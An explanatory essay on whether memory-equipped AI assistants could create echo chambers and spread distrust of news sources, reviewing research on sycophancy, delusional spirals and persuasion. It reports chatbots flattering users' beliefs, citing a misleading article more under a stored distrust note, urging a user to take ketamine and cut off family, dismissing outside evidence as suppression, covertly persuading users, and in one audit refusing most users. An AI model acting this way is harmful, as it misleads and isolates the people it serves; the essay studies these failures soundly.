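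To measure political balance, Hagar took the first three sources cited, subtracted the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number cited. A score of −1 means all the sources lean left, and +1 means they all lean right. The note about distrusting the media moved the average score 0.12 to the right, and so did the note that the user was a Republican. A shift of that size is like swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The note that the user was a Democrat moved the score only 0.035 to the left, which could be due to chance. The notes about the two occupations and the houseplant had no clear effect.

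All six models leaned left without any memory, so a shift to the right did not necessarily make the sources less balanced. For example, the distrust note moved GPT-6.1 Sol from −0.36 to about −0.17.

More worryingly, the models cited the misleading article 6.3 percentage points more often on average when the distrust note was in memory. The increase came entirely from Claude models, and mostly from one of them.

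| Model | Cited the misleading article, no memory | With the distrust note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% |
| The three OpenAI models | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage for a Claude model comes from 50 answers, so Opus 5.5 went from 12 of 50 to 27 of 50. Only that change is too large to explain by chance. Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, went slightly the other way, so this is a fault of a particular model and not an effect of memory on every assistant.

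Distrust of the media may not have caused the increase. The note also mentioned the user's theory about the election, and someone investigating electoral problems might want to see an article alleging them, whatever their view of newspapers. Testing the two statements separately would settle this. An assistant can also cite an article to refute it. Hagar counted citations but did not measure how the answers described the sources, so his results don't show whether the note led any model to disparage the press.

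He did not test a note like Ben's either, which names one newspaper the user distrusts. The results for notes about liking a publisher suggest that such a note could have a large effect, but a model might respond differently to dislike. Hagar also points out that TRACE does not reproduce any commercial assistant. Real memories are longer and messier than one note, which could weaken the effect. But a live search could strengthen it, because the model might use the memory to decide what to search for.

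### Why memory can increase agreement

Favouring a user's preferred sources is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy partly to training. Developers adjust a model to produce answers that human raters score highly, and raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

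Memory can make this worse because it may keep what the user said and lose the assistant's reply. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which keep only short statements from a conversation. The researchers used language models to write conversations in which a user expresses a plausible mistake about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a model a question that it would get wrong if it relied on that mistake. In the moral questions, the user held a principle that would justify an action most people consider wrong.

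The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any background.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The model did much better with the whole conversation than with a few statements from it. Bensal and colleagues attribute this to the systems storing the user's misconception and discarding the context that corrected it. They also used the moral questions to compare conversations in which the assistant had supported the user's mistake with ones in which it had objected. The objection lowered the rate of wrong answers from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. If an assistant had told Ben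 in March that his newspaper had a good record, a system like Mem0 might have kept his complaint and discarded the assistant's reply.

Having the user admit the mistake worked best, lowering Mem0's rate from 42.1% to 6.9%. This could help people who change their minds, but Ben still believes what he said about the newspaper and has no reason to take it back.

Memory can also help. When users' stored beliefs were right, the memories led models to correct between 72% and 87% of their wrong answers on moral questions, and about 40% on scientific ones. A user who rightly suspects that a website is fraudulent would want an assistant to remember that.

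Bensal and colleagues used artificial conversations, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and collected about 90 queries from each. Then they gave five models ten stories about personal conflicts, adapted from an online forum whose readers had decided that the narrator was in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted how often a model failed to suggest that the narrator had done anything wrong, both when it was given information about a student and when it wasn't.

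A short profile distilled from a student's conversations raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT 5.1 or Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Llama became more agreeable by 25 points when it received a student's full conversations, but also by 15 points when it received unrelated conversations that no student had written. Some of the agreement that looks tailored to a particular user may therefore be a side effect of giving a model more text.

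In a separate test, the students rated how well explanations of political issues matched their own views. Access to a student's conversations made no overall difference to how well explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini matched that student's views. The explanations moved towards a student's politics only when the models could correctly infer those politics. Hagar's results fit this pattern, since his models responded to the word "Republican" but not to an occupation that only suggested the person was one.

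The type of memory system matters too. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that many systems made models more sycophantic than giving them the full dialogue did, even where the systems improved accuracy overall. With one system, the rate at which GPT-4o mini gave in to users on questions of objective fact rose from 37% to 47%.

None of these three studies tested what models say about a newspaper's reliability, and most of the models are no longer current. Still, the results make it plausible that at least some assistants would agree with a user's stored complaint about a newspaper, though GPT 5.1's results show that this is not inevitable.

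### What agreement does to the user

The agreement matters only if it affects what Ben believes. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 266 people each considered a controversial topic, such as whether parents should track their children with GPS watches. Some read a fixed statement, while others debated a chatbot with its own opinion. The debaters' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's moved substantially towards theirs. Both the debaters and the chatbot moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the person it was debating.

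A person who persuades a chatbot may conclude that his arguments were good, though it might have accepted bad ones too. A single debate can't show whether months of such exchanges would make him more confident. In CJR's article on chatbot memory and news, the Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths warn of a feedback loop in which users become surer of their misconceptions. The article suggests that the same may happen with news sources and calls for research on it.

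Making an assistant tell the truth would not fully solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' theorem and talks to a sycophantic chatbot. Forcing the chatbot to be factual made the user less likely to become confident of something false, but did not prevent it.

This can happen through selection, even when a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in what the assistant says. Suppose there are ten true facts about Ben's newspaper, three that count against it and seven in its favour. Each unfavourable fact is twice as likely if the paper is dishonest than if it is honest, and each favourable fact is half as likely. If Ben starts with a credence of 0.5 that the paper is dishonest and learns all ten facts, he should end at 0.06. If the assistant mentions only the three unfavourable facts,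 and he doesn't realise that it chose them to suit him, he will end at 0.89.

### Delusions, family and friends

The most serious claims about assistants and distrust concern people who became deluded during long conversations with a chatbot, and in some cases withdrew from their families. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis". Au Yeung and colleagues, most of whom work at King's College London, prefer "AI-associated psychosis", because nobody has established that the chatbots cause it. The reported cases mostly involve delusions, such as users believing that they are uncovering hidden truths or that the chatbot is conscious and in love with them. The cases typically begin with ordinary use, and the beliefs grow stranger as the chatbot affirms them.

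Au Yeung and colleagues also describe people who withdraw from human contact and socialise only with the chatbot. They base this on press stories, individual case reports and their own clinical judgement, and say that nobody yet knows how common such patterns are. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have been ill without the chatbot.

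*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* recounts the well-known case of a man named Torres, drawing on Kashmir Hill's reporting in the *New York Times*. Torres had no history of mental illness, but within weeks of starting to talk to a chatbot, he came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. OpenAI told the newspaper it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

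Advice to stop seeing relatives cuts a person off from their views, which is how a bubble forms, but it doesn't necessarily make the person distrust them. If Torres still thought his family was honest, a phone call from them could have changed his mind. That would have been much less likely if the chatbot had also convinced him that they were lying.

Chat logs contain at least one case of a chatbot discrediting outside sources. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. One user, while discussing whether AI is conscious, showed the chatbot opposing evidence from articles and from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have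 worked very hard to suppress".

This resembles the cult leader's teaching in Nguyen's example, because it gives the user a reason to treat each denial as evidence of the plot.

The study can't show how often chatbots do this. Moore and colleagues had a language model search the logs for 28 kinds of behaviour, including explaining away evidence against the user's beliefs. When they checked a sample of 20 messages for that behaviour, a majority of the human raters confirmed none. They also looked for messages in which the chatbot claimed to understand the user better than anyone else does. A chatbot that says this places itself above the user's friends, but doesn't accuse them of lying. All 19 participants joined because something had gone wrong, so they can't represent ordinary users.

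The logs contain little about doctors. One user discussed supposed misdiagnoses of mental illness with a chatbot, but the researchers do not report in their summary that the chatbot turned the user against anyone treating them.

Most of the messages came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models behave better by having other models write the chatbot's next reply in 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 of these users. Delusional content appeared in 86% of the original replies that were scored for it, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for one version of Grok. Part of the improvement is an artefact, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o itself scored only 50% when they ran it again.

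Delusional content was more common in longer conversations. With GPT-5.4, adding 100 earlier messages raised its rate by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already produced such content. A one-question safety test could therefore miss a problem that appears after weeks of conversation.

In November 2025, two American legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of users and families. The claims included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. That August, it had announced changes including referrals to crisis lines and human review of conversations that suggest a risk of physical harm. The lawsuits' claims are allegations, and plaintiffs naturally quote the messages that help their case. To find out whether a chatbot turned someone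 against their family, a court would need the full conversations and evidence of how the family got on beforehand.

A person can also use an assistant to keep critics away even if it says nothing about them. *When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes how one of its two authors wrote an elaborate set of instructions for a language model to help him manage his own thinking. Within two days he was letting it make decisions for him and answering other people's criticism with text it had written, without telling them. Two people noticed that something was wrong, and he recovered after somebody interrupted him and he slept. He has bipolar disorder and had been short of sleep, so an episode of illness could explain much of this. But the case suggests that outsiders may notice a problem before the user does, which is a reason to worry about an assistant that disparages outsiders.

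### Whether one user and an assistant can form an echo chamber

Au Yeung and colleagues use "echo chamber of one" for a user and a chatbot that amplify each other's beliefs through agreement. Nguyen's definition also requires that outside sources be discredited. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that she has made a discovery in physics, and a flattering assistant brings her to 90%. Her sister, who is right about such things 70% of the time, tells her that she hasn't. The woman's confidence should fall to 79%, so the flattery has done some harm, but her sister can still influence her. If the assistant has also convinced her, as an echo chamber would, that her sister is jealous and would say the same about a real discovery, her confidence stays at 90%.

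Nguyen's definition also requires a community of people who rely on one another for knowledge. Ben relies on the assistant, and its answers depend partly on him through its memory, but the two form a community only in a weak sense. A group can shame or expel a member who changes his mind, while an assistant will usually accept the change. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, the assistant's answers soon changed too.

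Nguyen's personal echo chambers come closer, since they need no organised group. They arise on what he calls cognitive islands, subjects in which only an expert can recognise another expert. Taste in music may be one, but physics isn't, because outsiders can judge it by the machines built on it. A sincere listener with a poor ear will pick critics who share her taste, their advice will make her ear worse, and she will then pick worse critics, all without anyone lying to her. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.

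An assistant that remembers her opinions could speed this up, because she would no longer have to look for critics who agree with her. In Bensal and colleagues' experiment, memory did the most damage on moral questions and much less on science. That may be because morality is a cognitive island, as Nguyen suspects. A simpler explanation is that a model may treat a user's moral principle as a preference to respect, but a false claim about chemistry as an error.

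A laboratory can test whether the water contains lead, so this is not that kind of question. The result would also give Ben evidence about the newspaper.

Ben and his assistant can reproduce the most important feature of an echo chamber, though they are not one in Nguyen's full sense. If Ben trusts the assistant highly and it keeps telling him that the newspaper lies, he will dismiss the paper's reports just as he would if his friends had told him so. But unlike someone who hears this from friends, he can ask the same question again with the assistant's memory turned off, if it has that setting. If the answer then includes the newspaper's report, or drops the caution about the paper, he has some evidence that the assistant had been repeating his own opinion to him.

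## Whether assistants could spread lasting distrust through a population

An assistant that repeats Ben's low opinion of the newspaper back to him affects only Ben. Distrust could spread much further if assistants gave millions of people the same unfair warning, or if rival assistants warned rival groups about each other's sources. The argument that this could happen, and that the distrust would last, has five premises:

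1. Many people rely on a few assistants to judge sources.
2. They trust the assistants more than the sources the assistants judge.
3. The assistants warn people about whole classes of sources.
4. The warnings change whom people trust outside the conversation.
5. The discredited sources are the ones that could have exposed the assistants' errors.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%.

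### How many people use assistants for news, and how far they trust them

The best recent figures come from *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey covering more than 40 countries and territories by the Reuters Institute, an Oxford research centre that studies journalism.

| Survey answer | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Use a chatbot for news at least weekly | 10% (7% a year earlier) |
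| Call chatbots their main source of news | 1% |
| Trust most news most of the time | 37% |
| Trust news from chatbots | 20% |
| Trust news from chatbots, among users | 44% |
| Trust news from chatbots, among non-users | 17% |

About a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed. So not many people rely on assistants to judge the news yet. That may change, because the use of chatbots for news is growing and is highest among the young (17% in the youngest group, 5% in the oldest). It is also higher than average among people on the far left and far right. Asking about sources is especially common in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free and a second opinion on a newspaper may be valuable.

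The survey probably understates how many people get an AI's view of a source. It covered standalone chatbots but not the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. It also covered only news, and someone who asks an AI which candidate supports a new hospital may not think of that as news. Use during elections could therefore be quite different from what the survey found.

In the figures for the general public, people are much more likely to trust the news than a chatbot's version of it, which is a real obstacle to assistants spreading distrust. Suppose Ana is 80% confident that a newspaper is honest, and an assistant tells her it isn't. Her confidence should fall to 50% if she thinks the assistant is right about newspapers 80% of the time, but only to 77% if she thinks it is right 55% of the time.

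Chatbot users seem to trust chatbots more than the public trusts the news (44% against 37%), but the comparison is unfair because heavy users of chatbots for news are unusually interested in news and may also trust newspapers more than average. People can also trust a chatbot's summary of the day's events without trusting its opinion of the newspaper that reported them.

However, a warning can work even if people don't generally trust AI much. Most people know nothing about a small newspaper in another town, so they might believe even a mediocre adviser's opinion of it. People also seem to resist an AI less than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those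 who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed, so there was little point in arguing. People would probably defend a newspaper they had read for 30 years more vigorously than their exercise routine.

### How broad the warnings are

So far, assistants seem more likely to warn users too little about sources than too much. In NewsGuard's audit of election answers, the chatbots almost never mentioned that a website was partisan. xAI told Grok to assume that the media are biased, which shows how easily a developer can write a blanket rule, but it also told Grok not to repeat this to users.

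An assistant can discredit a whole class of sources without naming it. Loru and colleagues found that three models wrongly flagged reliable right-leaning websites more often than other reliable ones. A conservative who asked such a model about her favourite sites one by one would be warned about many of them, and might conclude that most of the conservative press is unreliable. Or she might decide that the assistant is biased and switch to one that rates her newspapers more favourably. The unfair warnings could then help to divide the public between rival assistants.

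### Whether conversations with AI change trust in other sources

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. It was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for a charity. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, because coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as opinions.

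No published experiment seems to have tested whether an assistant's warning about a newspaper changes how people treat that newspaper's later reports. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the argument that assistants could spread lasting distrust depends on that effect.

The conspiracy experiments with 3,996 people in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) found a change in trust in AI, not in other sources.

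Other results suggest that AI could soften distrust. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people felt less hostile to the other side of a political dispute when they believed an AI had written its message. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less sure of their opinions for up to 21 days, but that an AI instructed to make them surer did not do so. If trust works the same way, an assistant could more easily weaken people's trust in a newspaper they like than deepen their dislike of one they already distrust.

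### The eight-week experiment

The best evidence that assistants have little influence in ordinary use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

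Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers point out that a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably exaggerate the danger to democracy.

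Other work fits this conclusion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but had no measurable effect when they only gave information. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli asks why such persuasive systems have had no visible effect on real politics, and finds no evidence of persuasion outside research studies. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon argues that people may be harder to influence in the real world than in an experiment.

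An experiment that measures opinions can't settle the question about trust, however, because a warning about a source may not change anyone's opinion until that source reports something. Suppose Ana is 80% confident that her water is safe, and an assistant convinces her that the local newspaper is only guessing about such things. A researcher who asks her about the water that evening will find her still at 80% and conclude that the warning had no effect. A week later the newspaper, which is actually right 70% of the time, reports that the water is unsafe. Her confidence should fall to 63%, but it stays at 80% because she thinks the newspaper is guessing. The warning made a difference of 17 points, which the researcher missed by asking before the report came out.

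In Guess and colleagues' homepage experiment, partisan news sites barely affected opinions but lowered trust in the mainstream media.

Warning people about a source also differs from persuading them about a policy. The covert chatbot in the experiment could try to persuade users only when an economic policy came up, whereas a third of the people who use chatbots for news already ask them to judge sources. The chatbot also argued against what people already thought, while many warnings would confirm a suspicion the user already had.

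Even so, the result should make anyone less worried. If two months of deliberate argument moved opinions by one point, an occasional remark about a newspaper probably won't transform a reader's view of the press. A better test would give some people an assistant that unfairly criticised one little-known but accurate newspaper for several weeks. The researchers would then show everyone two true reports, one from that newspaper and one from a paper the assistant had never mentioned, and compare how far each changed people's minds. They would also need to retract the criticism and check months later whether trust had recovered.

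### Links and outside checks

Users can catch an assistant's mistakes by following its links. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so nearly half of those users say they click regularly. Chatbot users are also more likely than users of search engines or social media to click through to verify the news or find out about the source. People may exaggerate in surveys how careful they are, but these figures are not evidence that everyone accepts a chatbot's word.

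Links are less useful against distrust than against ordinary errors. If the assistant has convinced Ana that the paper publishes lies, reading the original report won't help her, and she needs a link to a source she still trusts.

Whether such an alternative exists depends on which sources the assistant has discredited. Much of what the public knows about assistants' mistakes comes from journalists, such as the *New York Times* reporters who compared Grok's answers under different system prompts. An assistant that taught people to distrust the mainstream media would therefore weaken an important check on itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the means of verifying information work less well when people lose trust in them, just as people need them more.

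But university researchers, courts, competing companies and users who compare answers can find an assistant's errors, just as journalists can. An assistant would have to discredit nearly all of them to avoid correction, and many people would find such a broad warning suspicious.

### One echo chamber, several, or none

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) distinguishes belief homogenization, in which people come to think alike, from belief reinforcement, in which each person becomes surer of what they already thought. Assistants could have either effect. If people also came to distrust outside sources, homogenization could lead to one shared echo chamber, while reinforcement could lead to several rival ones.

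A shared echo chamber could arise by accident, because everyone who uses the same assistant is exposed to the same mistakes. Suppose a newspaper is honest, but any adviser has a 20% chance of wrongly calling it dishonest. If five neighbours ask five independent advisers, the chance that they all hear the false accusation is about 1 in 3,000. If they all ask the same assistant, and it gives everybody the same answer, the chance is 1 in 5. When the neighbours discuss the newspaper afterwards, their agreement will look like five independent opinions, although it all comes from one assistant.

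Competition makes this less likely. If some of the neighbours use a different assistant, they may hear that the newspaper is fine, and the disagreement would give all of them a reason to look further. NewsGuard's audit showed that assistants behave differently, but they also share some mistakes. The models that unfairly marked down right-leaning sites came from three separate companies. A second assistant is therefore a useful check, but a weaker one than it would be if its mistakes were independent of the first's.

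Competition could also produce rival echo chambers, if each side of politics adopts its own assistant. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. Each chatbot could use only certain websites, and its accuracy depended partly on which ones. People who chose a chatbot for its politics were therefore also choosing its sources, which would put them in an epistemic bubble even if the chatbot never criticised the sources it left out.

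A single assistant can also divide people by treating them differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted conversations with users who differed only in the politics they revealed in small talk. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, even on subjects the user had expressed no view on, such as gun control. Claude refused to answer most users.

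*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) concludes that developers could build models that both liberals and conservatives broadly trust, so the division isn't inevitable. The study collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers from 7,434 people. On average, liberals liked the models' default answers more than conservatives did, except for Grok's.

If neither kind of echo chamber develops, assistants might remain one source among many, which is closest to how most people use them now. A worse possibility is that people come to distrust everyone, including assistants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people give up looking for the truth because checking anything has become too hard. This wouldn't be an echo chamber, because there would be no highly trusted insiders, but Ana would still ignore the report about the lead.

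### A model of political sorting

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) examined how rival assistants might develop without anybody planning it. They suggest that people choose an assistant that suits their politics, and its developer then trains it on their feedback. This moves the assistant closer to its users' views, which gives the next users a stronger political reason to choose or avoid it. Törnberg and colleagues call this the centrifugal alignment spiral.

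The evidence that politics affects which AI system people choose comes from an earlier experiment, in which 1,884 Americans evaluated four systems and then chose one to help them answer questions. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they earned money for accurate answers. Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

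To test the effect of feedback, the researchers trained two copies of each of three small open models. They based the feedback on opinion surveys, with one copy learning from an imaginary audience of 90% Democrats and the other from one of 90% Republicans. Then they asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties strongly disagree.

| Model | Questions on which the two copies disagreed |
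|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% |

The researchers repeated the training five times for each model, and each time the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Some of the disagreement may still be random, and the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience to measure how much. The training was also deliberately strong. Under a gentler version, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

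Finally, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four assistants, each with a political position between −1 (left) and +1 (right). Half of the users clustered around −0.4 and half around +0.4, while the assistants began close to 0. In each of 100 rounds, users chose an assistant, usually favouring one with a similar position, and gave it feedback that reflected their own views. Each assistant then moved from its position z to

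z + η(f − z) − λz,

where f is the average feedback from its users. The number η controls how strongly feedback changes the assistant, and λ controls how strongly its developer pulls it back towards neutral. In the main simulation η was 0.05 and λ was 0.01. An assistant at 0.10 whose users averaged 0.30 would therefore move to 0.109. If it kept the same users, it would eventually settle at 0.25. But as it moves to the right it attracts more right-leaning users, which raises the average and draws it further.

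The assistants drifted apart, and so did their audiences. The assistants' final positions correlated at 0.974 with their starting ones, so tiny accidental initial differences largely determined whether an assistant ended up on the left or the right. The drift mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback among the assistants or trained each one on all the feedback. In a separate test on a very small language model, pooling the feedback reduced disagreement between two copies from 31.9% to 3.8%.

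The main simulation makes the spiral look more likely than the evidence does. It assumes that how much users care about politics is near the upper limit of what the human experiment could support, and that feedback changes assistants about as much as it did under the stronger training. Across the full range of plausible settings, the assistants drifted apart in some simulations but not others. Nobody has yet shown that users notice the differences that feedback creates and choose assistants based on them.

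The simulation also doesn't measure trust in sources. An assistant could move to the right and still describe a left-leaning newspaper fairly. The spiral would create rival echo chambers, and not just rival bubbles, only if users rewarded their assistant for attacking the other side's sources. This is plausible, since the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer those that match their own beliefs, but the simulation doesn't test it.

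### Durable and permanent distrust

Distrust is durable if it lasts for months or years when nobody corrects it, and permanent only if correction would fail. Several effects of persuasion are durable. For example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. None of these effects is known to be permanent. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a later correction reversed the conspiracy beliefs that the AI had instilled.

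A developer can fix an unfair instruction quickly. xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt several times within two weeks in July 2025. But earlier users won't learn that the instruction was wrong just because the developer removed it, and those who never ask about the newspaper again will keep the opinion they formed.

The newspaper may also be unable to recover. Suppose it needs 3,000 subscribers to pay its staff and has 3,200. An assistant's unfair warning leads 300 subscribers to cancel, so the paper dismisses the reporter who covers the water company. A month later the developer removes the warning and all 300 return. The paper now has to find and train another reporter, and nobody will ever write the stories the first one would have found in the meantime. Only 1% of people use chatbots as their main source of news, so assistants' warnings alone are unlikely to close many newspapers at present,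 but they could close one that was already struggling.

An old warning can also survive in later models' training data. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI reports news that other AI systems take in and spread further. If enough people quoted an assistant's false claim that a newspaper is unreliable in posts and articles, a later model could learn that the newspaper has a bad reputation and repeat the claim, which would look like independent confirmation. Developers could remove such texts from the training data or add corrections, but they would first have to discover that the claim was false.

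People may not repeat everything an assistant tells them. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after hearing an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory. Arguments against the theory greatly changed what people wrote, while arguments for it had little effect. If the same is true of warnings about sources, false warnings would spread less easily than their effect on the people who hear them suggests.

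### Epistemic lock-in

Epistemic lock-in is a state in which a society's beliefs can no longer be corrected, or only with great difficulty. A government could try to cause it by closing newspapers and jailing critics. Distrust could in principle cause it without force, because nobody would believe the critics even if they kept publishing.

Coeckelbergh (2025) explains in *AI and Epistemic Agency* how people can remain free to change their minds but find it harder to do so. In his example, Claire grew up among racists and later learns that science doesn't support their beliefs. She is free to give those beliefs up, but an AI system might make that harder by showing her propaganda, surrounding her with people who agree with her family, or telling her that skin colour correlates with success without explaining why. He compares this to a supermarket that puts certain products where customers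 will notice them first but still lets them buy whatever they like.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), a review by Yang, Casper and colleagues, identifies three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs, none of which requires coercion. AI can persuade and manipulate people, it can lead them to hand their thinking over to it ("cognitive offloading"), and feedback loops among people and AI systems can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. Yang and colleagues expect the three to amplify one another. They think the feedback loops already make ideas more uniform and might also divide people into separate groups.

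Applied to distrust, persuasion could turn people against a source, and offloading could leave them less able to notice that this was a mistake. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that even a reliable model can have the second effect, because people who can get correct answers without understanding them have less reason to learn how to assess a claim. Feedback loops could then pass the mistake on to later models. For the result to be lock-in, and not just a long-lasting error, all of these conditions would have to hold:

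- Nearly everyone relies on assistants that share the false verdict, or each large group relies on one that discredits the other groups' sources.
- The verdict covers every source that could correct it, including rival assistants.
- People don't check for themselves, and events don't bring the mistake to their attention.
- Developers leave the verdict in place, because they haven't noticed the mistake or because their users like it.
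- Later models, and people too young to remember the discredited sources, learn the same verdict.

*A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a similar hypothetical scenario with rival groups. People defer more and more to AI systems caught in stable, self-reinforcing loops, and a coalition forms behind each system. The scenario is speculative and assumes AI far more powerful than today's assistants. People still get most of their news elsewhere, and companies compete to find fault with each other's products.

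*AI for epistemics* suggests that feedback loops could make collective reasoning much better as well as much worse, and that AI could help people trace where a claim came from and find the best arguments on both sides. If assistants did this well, people might learn to expect evidence for every warning and abandon an assistant that couldn't provide it.

Lock-in would also be harder to sustain on some subjects than on others. Lead in a town's water eventually makes people ill, and a doctor can find it in their blood even if they distrust the newspapers. A false belief about who started a war 60 years ago may never cause problems that lead people to question it.
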